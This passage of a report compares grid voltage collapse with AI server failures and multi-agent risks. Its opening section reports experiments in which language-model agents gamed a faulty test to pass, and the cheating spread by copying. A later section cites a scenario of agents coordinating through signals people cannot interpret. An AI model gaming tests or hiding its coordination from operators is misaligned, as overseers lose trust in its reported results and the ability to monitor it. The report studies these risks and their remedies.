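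Vaid also placed one scripted cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' previous code, unlabelled. On the first problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Copying does not explain all of this, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and seeing honest teammates fail also made cheating more likely. A branching-process estimate of how many further cheats each one caused would have to separate copying from these other causes. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

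The cheating spread through contagion of behaviour, not overload. Each agent worked on a private copy of the problem with its own allowance of tool calls, so one agent's cheating used up nothing that another needed and did not make anyone else's task harder. A failed power line adds to the load on other lines, but a cheat affects only agents that see it and respond to it, and some models do not respond. More servers or computing time would therefore not have stopped the spread.

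The remedies change what agents see. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop others from copying it.

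All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it appears, but not how often it appears in working teams. Copying could also lead to an overload if agents copied a habit of taking more, as the simulated users did when they imitated successful harvesters.

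## Where the comparison between grids and AI systems holds and fails

Grid failures and AI failures can look alike but have different mechanisms. The table compares each event and experiment with a voltage collapse on five features. "Controllers" means whatever sets how much is drawn from the shared system, such as tap changers, the retry software around a model, or AI agents. A collapse requires the features in the first two columns. A hidden limit helps explain why the controllers don't stop in time, and the last two features can make a failure larger or faster.

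| Case | Controllers push harder when underserved | Total output falls past a peak | Local measurements hide the peak | Protective actions remove capacity | Controllers respond alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-current network (model) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in the model | Yes |
| Tokyo, 1987 | Probably | Yes | Probably | Not at the start | Yes |
| South-East Europe, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
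| North America, 2003 | Partly | No sign of it in Ohio | Not applicable | Yes | Partly |
| Virginia, 2024 | No, they disconnected | No | Not applicable | No, they removed demand | Yes |
| Iberia, 2025 | No, they disconnected | No | Not applicable | Yes | Partly |
| Retry storm on a model server | Yes | Useful output only | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cache collapse on a model server | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
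| Seven agents, fixed capacity | No | No | Not applicable | No | In blocs |
| Sixteen agents, two servers | No | No | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Shared energy reserve | No | Yes, in later rounds | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Harvesting game | No | Yes, in later rounds | Partly | No | Through imitation |
| Agents sharing forks | No | No, but a deadlock can stop it | Not applicable | No | Often |
| Copied cheating | No | No | Not applicable | No | Through copying |

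In the retry storm, the server stayed as busy as before but did little useful work. In the cache collapse, no agent requested more than usual, but the load rose because slower calls kept more sessions active. In these two cases, protective actions removed capacity only indirectly, when the server discarded half-processed prompts or held memory for replies it could not yet start.

The blackout in South-East Europe is the only real event that clearly has all five features. Among the AI cases, the two server failures come closest. Most of the experiments with groups of agents have only the last feature, which was also the main one in Virginia. The AI evidence for a collapse-like failure is therefore strongest in the server failures, where the models' own choices mattered least.

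### Stable alone, unstable together

The grid and the servers have a deeper similarity that the table doesn't show. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace lasting software failures to parts that can each recover on their own but destabilise one another, and the direct-current network contains such a pair.

On the intact line, the two loads have an unstable equilibrium at a total conductance of 2.618, or 1.309 each. If one load's conductance drifts slightly too low while the other's stays fixed, the load receives too little power, its controller raises the conductance, and the deviation shrinks at a rate of 0.021. The same is true of the other load. But if both drift by the same amount, the deviation grows at a rate of 0.034, because each controller's correction takes power from the other load. Avraam and colleagues note that such a point can be a local Nash equilibrium without being stable. Testing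 each controller separately, with the rest of the network held fixed, would therefore not reveal the instability.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe. The two loads are a small, exact example of this.

Some remedies also carry over. Farahbakhsh and colleagues advise designers to postpone actions that could destabilise other parts until the whole system has settled, and then to introduce them tentatively. Grid engineers follow a similar principle when they set tap changers at higher voltages to move before those at lower ones. But software designers can sometimes remove a harmful interaction, as in a cache failure that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe, whereas grid engineers cannot change how a line's voltage depends on its current.

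### A lost equilibrium and an escaped one

In a classic voltage collapse, the lasting loss of a line or generator leaves the grid with no workable equilibrium. In the AI server experiments, a workable equilibrium still existed after the surge, but the surge had left the server unable to reach it.

The closer comparison is with the motors that Van Cutsem describes, which stall during a long short circuit and can't speed up again afterwards.

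Lu and colleagues tested this idea in simulation by giving servers the same history up to the end of a surge and varying only the arrival rate afterward. Each server began at half its overload rate, the arrival rate that would overwhelm it without a surge, and then faced a surge of 300%. With only the GPU's own cache, the server recovered in all three runs when arrivals fell to 10% of the overload rate, and in none when they fell to 20%. With a larger second cache, it always recovered at 20%, sometimes at 30 or 40%, and never at 50%. After a surge of 100%, neither server became trapped at any rate tested, up to 90%.

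A system that has only left its equilibrium may need just a temporary remedy, such as the cap on active sessions that Valse and Jannesari later removed.

The difference also affects testing. Van Cutsem distinguishes static methods, which check whether an equilibrium exists after an outage, from simulations that follow the grid through time. Static methods are faster, but they can miss cases where an equilibrium exists but the grid doesn't reach it. An ordinary capacity test of an AI server has the same limitation. A server can handle the expected traffic for hours and still fail to recover from ten minutes of heavier traffic, so engineers have to test it with surges and check whether it recovers.

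Ordinary safeguards may not help. A motor's thermal protection must tolerate the high current of a normal start, so operators can't rely on it to disconnect a stalled motor. Large industrial motors have separate low-voltage protection, but the small motors in air conditioners usually don't. Similarly, an operator can mistake a trapped server for one with an ordinary overload.

An AI service can also lose its equilibrium altogether if the rate of incoming requests permanently exceeds its maximum completion rate, or if enough of its servers fail.

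### The argument that AI agents could destabilise systems

The broadest published argument is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It names three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that can lead to failure. One factor is destabilising dynamics, in which agents that adapt to one another produce runaway or unpredictable effects.

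A group of AI agents can be modeled as a dynamical system, which is a set of rules for how the agents' actions and surroundings change over time. If the agents learn, their strategies change too. Such a system may settle at an equilibrium, cycle without settling, or become chaotic, with tiny differences at the start leading to very different outcomes. A small outside change can also create or destroy an equilibrium, as happens at the tip of the nose curve.

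This argument has a firm mathematical basis for simple learning programs. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each possible action from experience. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it will find the best strategy, but several agents with partly conflicting goals can cycle indefinitely. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research covers small, abstract games with simple AI systems, and in 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. They name power grids, financial markets and battlefields as settings where advanced agents could cause instability.

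Hammond and colleagues suggest that instability could become much worse if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure "monoculture collapse" and expect it even when one organisation controls every agent. The experiments with identical agents and two servers support this concern, though only a few jobs were lost.

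In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to agents from different organisations. They wrote the framework for the Australian government to help organisations and policymakers identify who could control each risk. They expect new failures as agents cross organisational boundaries, partly because no single organisation's controls can reach all the agents involved. The framework organises existing evidence but does not measure how often such failures occur.

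### The 2010 flash crash

Writers on these risks often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Rooney (2010), in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, reports that US regulators traced it to a large investor's automated program that was selling E-Mini futures, contracts for betting on the S&P 500 share index. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program set its pace by trading volume, not by time or price. Its sales raised the volume, which made it sell faster.

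An invented example shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose the program makes a tenth of all trades, and other traders resell each contract it sells four times. Volume then settles at twice its level without the program. If they resell each contract nine times, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or the market runs out of buyers.

The cause of the crash is in dispute. Chilton (2010), a member of the commission that regulates US futures trading, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and buyers were already scarce when the program began to sell 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' findings had not convinced everyone involved in trading. Hammond and colleagues cite later research concluding that high-frequency trading programs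 did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. These accounts are partly compatible, since a feedback loop can do much more damage in a market that is already short of buyers.

The crash is good evidence that automated trading can amplify a fall within minutes, but it is a weak parallel to voltage collapse. The program sold faster because volume rose, not because of an unmet need. Prices also rebounded soon afterwards instead of staying low. The programs followed trading rules, so the crash is not evidence of how agents based on language models would respond.

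### From smart-grid agents to a blackout

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, connect AI agents to grid failure most directly. They imagine a power grid in which agents run household devices, trade electricity, forecast demand and relieve overloaded lines. Their path to a blackout has these steps:

1. The agents learn to coordinate by exchanging signals that they have developed themselves.
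2. People can't interpret the signals, so operators struggle to monitor the agents or diagnose errors.
3. The agents coordinate well in familiar conditions but badly when something unexpected happens.
4. A malfunction or an attacker's false signals make the coordination break down.
5. A local disturbance spreads through the grid and causes a large blackout.

Research supports some of the individual steps, but the full sequence is hypothetical. Agents trained together have developed their own signals, and Darius and colleagues cite a method that reduced communication between smart-grid agents by 30 to 40% without making the voltage less stable. They also cite a 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 225,000 households in Ukraine, but it shows only that interference with control systems can cause a blackout.

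The scenario also doesn't depend on the mechanism of voltage collapse, since the agents need not increase their draw as the supply fails. Household agents could lead to voltage collapse more directly if they restored normal consumption soon after a voltage drop. In the simulations of small local generators, immediately restoring customers' voltage made the collapse happen about a minute earlier. Agents could have the same effect without exchanging any signals.

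Darius and colleagues also describe trading agents that imitate one another and drive up electricity prices. They point to similar herding in energy markets during past crises, but do not claim that mature trading agents would follow prices blindly. A price bubble would not by itself lower a grid's voltage, but if many devices responded to the same price, demand could change suddenly.

The claims in this debate rest on very different kinds of evidence:

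| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software services can stay degraded after a temporary shock | Incident reports from real services |
| Retries or a full cache can do this to an AI model server | Hardware experiments with artificial or recorded calls |
| AI agents can crowd onto one resource or copy one another | Experiments with language models |
| Trading programs can amplify a market fall | Market records from 2010, with the cause in dispute |
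| Learning agents can cycle or become chaotic | Mathematics and simple games |
| Smart-grid agents could cause a blackout through their own signals | Scenario |

### Calculating the limit

Engineers can calculate a grid's limits before anything fails, because its currents and voltages obey known physical laws. In the simplest method that Van Cutsem describes, a program removes one line or generator from a model and searches for voltages that would let the grid serve its full load. If the search finds none, the outage would probably cause a collapse, although the search can also fail for purely numerical reasons. Improved methods shorten each step when the errors start to grow, and the largest remaining errors show where the problem is.

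The calculation depends on how the loads behave as well as on physical laws, and the mix of loads varies with place, season and time of day. The air conditioners that researchers measured after the 2024 blackout had a nose curve quite unlike the textbook one. Grid engineers therefore rely on measurements too.

AI servers are less predictable than grids, but engineers can still estimate some of their limits. In Lu and colleagues' model, the cache begins to fail when the number of active sessions reaches about

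N = 1.9C / c,

where C is the cache's capacity and c is the average length of an active conversation. For their cache of 1.09 million tokens and an average of, say, 30,000 tokens per conversation, the limit is about 69 sessions. Their hardware runs began with 42. The factor of 1.9 comes from measurements, however, and may differ on other servers. To set up their BASIN controller, they add load in steps and record where the hit rate drops.

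Alvaro and colleagues use a formal model of retry storms to work out which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry rules make a lasting failure possible. Neither method predicts what a group of AI agents will request, which is much harder to calculate than the capacity of the server they use.

### Queues and extra servers

AI systems have an advantage over grids because requests can wait in a queue, while a grid has to match supply and demand almost instantly, apart from what it can store. Researchers got stuck servers working again by making sessions wait, without refusing any.

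The advantage shrinks as the normal load rises. If a server can complete at most D sessions per minute and λ new ones arrive, Lu and colleagues' model gives the time needed to clear S waiting sessions as roughly

S / (D − λ).

In the invented example from the cache experiments, D is 5. A queue of 50 clears in 25 minutes if 3 sessions arrive per minute, in 100 minutes if 4.5 arrive, and in more than eight hours if 4.9 arrive. Waiting can also start a failure, as it did in the retry storm, so a queue helps only if clients neither give up nor resend their requests.

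Operators can also add servers much faster than a utility can build a power line. Adding servers is especially useful when the system has left an equilibrium that still exists. A new server has no backlog, so it could take all new sessions while the trapped server finishes its old ones. The operator would have to increase the new server's traffic gradually, because a server with an empty cache can become trapped too.

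A larger cache lets a server recover from surges at higher loads, but a surge can still trap it. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a server with only the GPU's own cache could recover from a 100% surge at loads of up to 9 sessions per minute. Adding a second cache 40 times as large raised that limit to 19.5. In another test, a 300% surge trapped the server at loads as low as 3.5 sessions per minute, or 5.5 on GPUs with about twice the memory. Across the GPUs and cache sizes in that test, the lowest load at which the server became trapped was always between 46% and 70% of the overload rate. If operators use new capacity to serve more users, they can end up as exposed as before. Some researchers believe that growing demand uses up the spare capacity of power grids in the same way.

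### Agents that communicate and agents that change

Unlike tap changers, AI agents can negotiate, take turns, warn each other or ask each other to hold back. In the experiments, messages sometimes prevented deadlocks and reduced cheating, but shared information also made some agents crowd together.

Communication helps most when it gives agents information they lack and leads them to act together. If one agent on an overloaded power line understood the danger but was the only one to reduce its demand, it would only lose power to the others. Reasoning also doesn't help if the agent doesn't control the action that causes the overload, as in the retry storm.

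AI agents are also harder to characterise than most grid equipment. Engineers can test a tap changer once and expect it to follow the same rule for years. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a language model's response, and that scientists still find such unreliability difficult to characterise. In the experiment with 17 agents on a circle, one model's agents either aligned or stayed scattered from the same positions, depending on the description. A safety margin measured for one set of instructions and one model version may therefore not hold if either changes.

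This variability could sometimes prevent agents from all acting the same way at once, but operators can't rely on it. If many agents use the same model, an update could change all of their behaviour on the same day. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might need to control when the most important systems are updated and limit the size and frequency of those updates. They also point out that the usual documentation for an AI model describes a fixed system, so it can miss the behaviour of agents that keep learning after release.

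### Who can act on the whole system

Someone has to be able to reduce the load when local controllers won't. A grid has control rooms with measurements from across their area and the authority to disconnect customers. Groups of AI agents may have nothing equivalent, but this depends on where they operate. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework distinguishes three settings:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Similar case |
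|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | A company's own group of coding agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Interconnected national power grids |
| Open environment | No central authority | Agents that meet on the open internet |

Even grids often lack a single operator who sees everything, as in Ohio in 2003 and South-East Europe in 2024.

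AI model servers are in some ways easier to control than power grids. The agents may belong to thousands of customers, but the provider runs the server and can limit retries, pause sessions or refuse new ones without the agents' cooperation. The lack of a common operator is a bigger problem in open environments, where agents may share several services and no single provider can see the total demand.

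Hammond and colleagues propose remedies that resemble load shedding and tap-changer blocking. Rules could force agents to pause or return to an earlier strategy when a system passes a set threshold, limit how many agents interact, or charge more for use at busy times. The temporary halt in trading during the stock market's flash crash is a precedent for such a pause. But a pause helps only if it lasts long enough and reduces the load enough.
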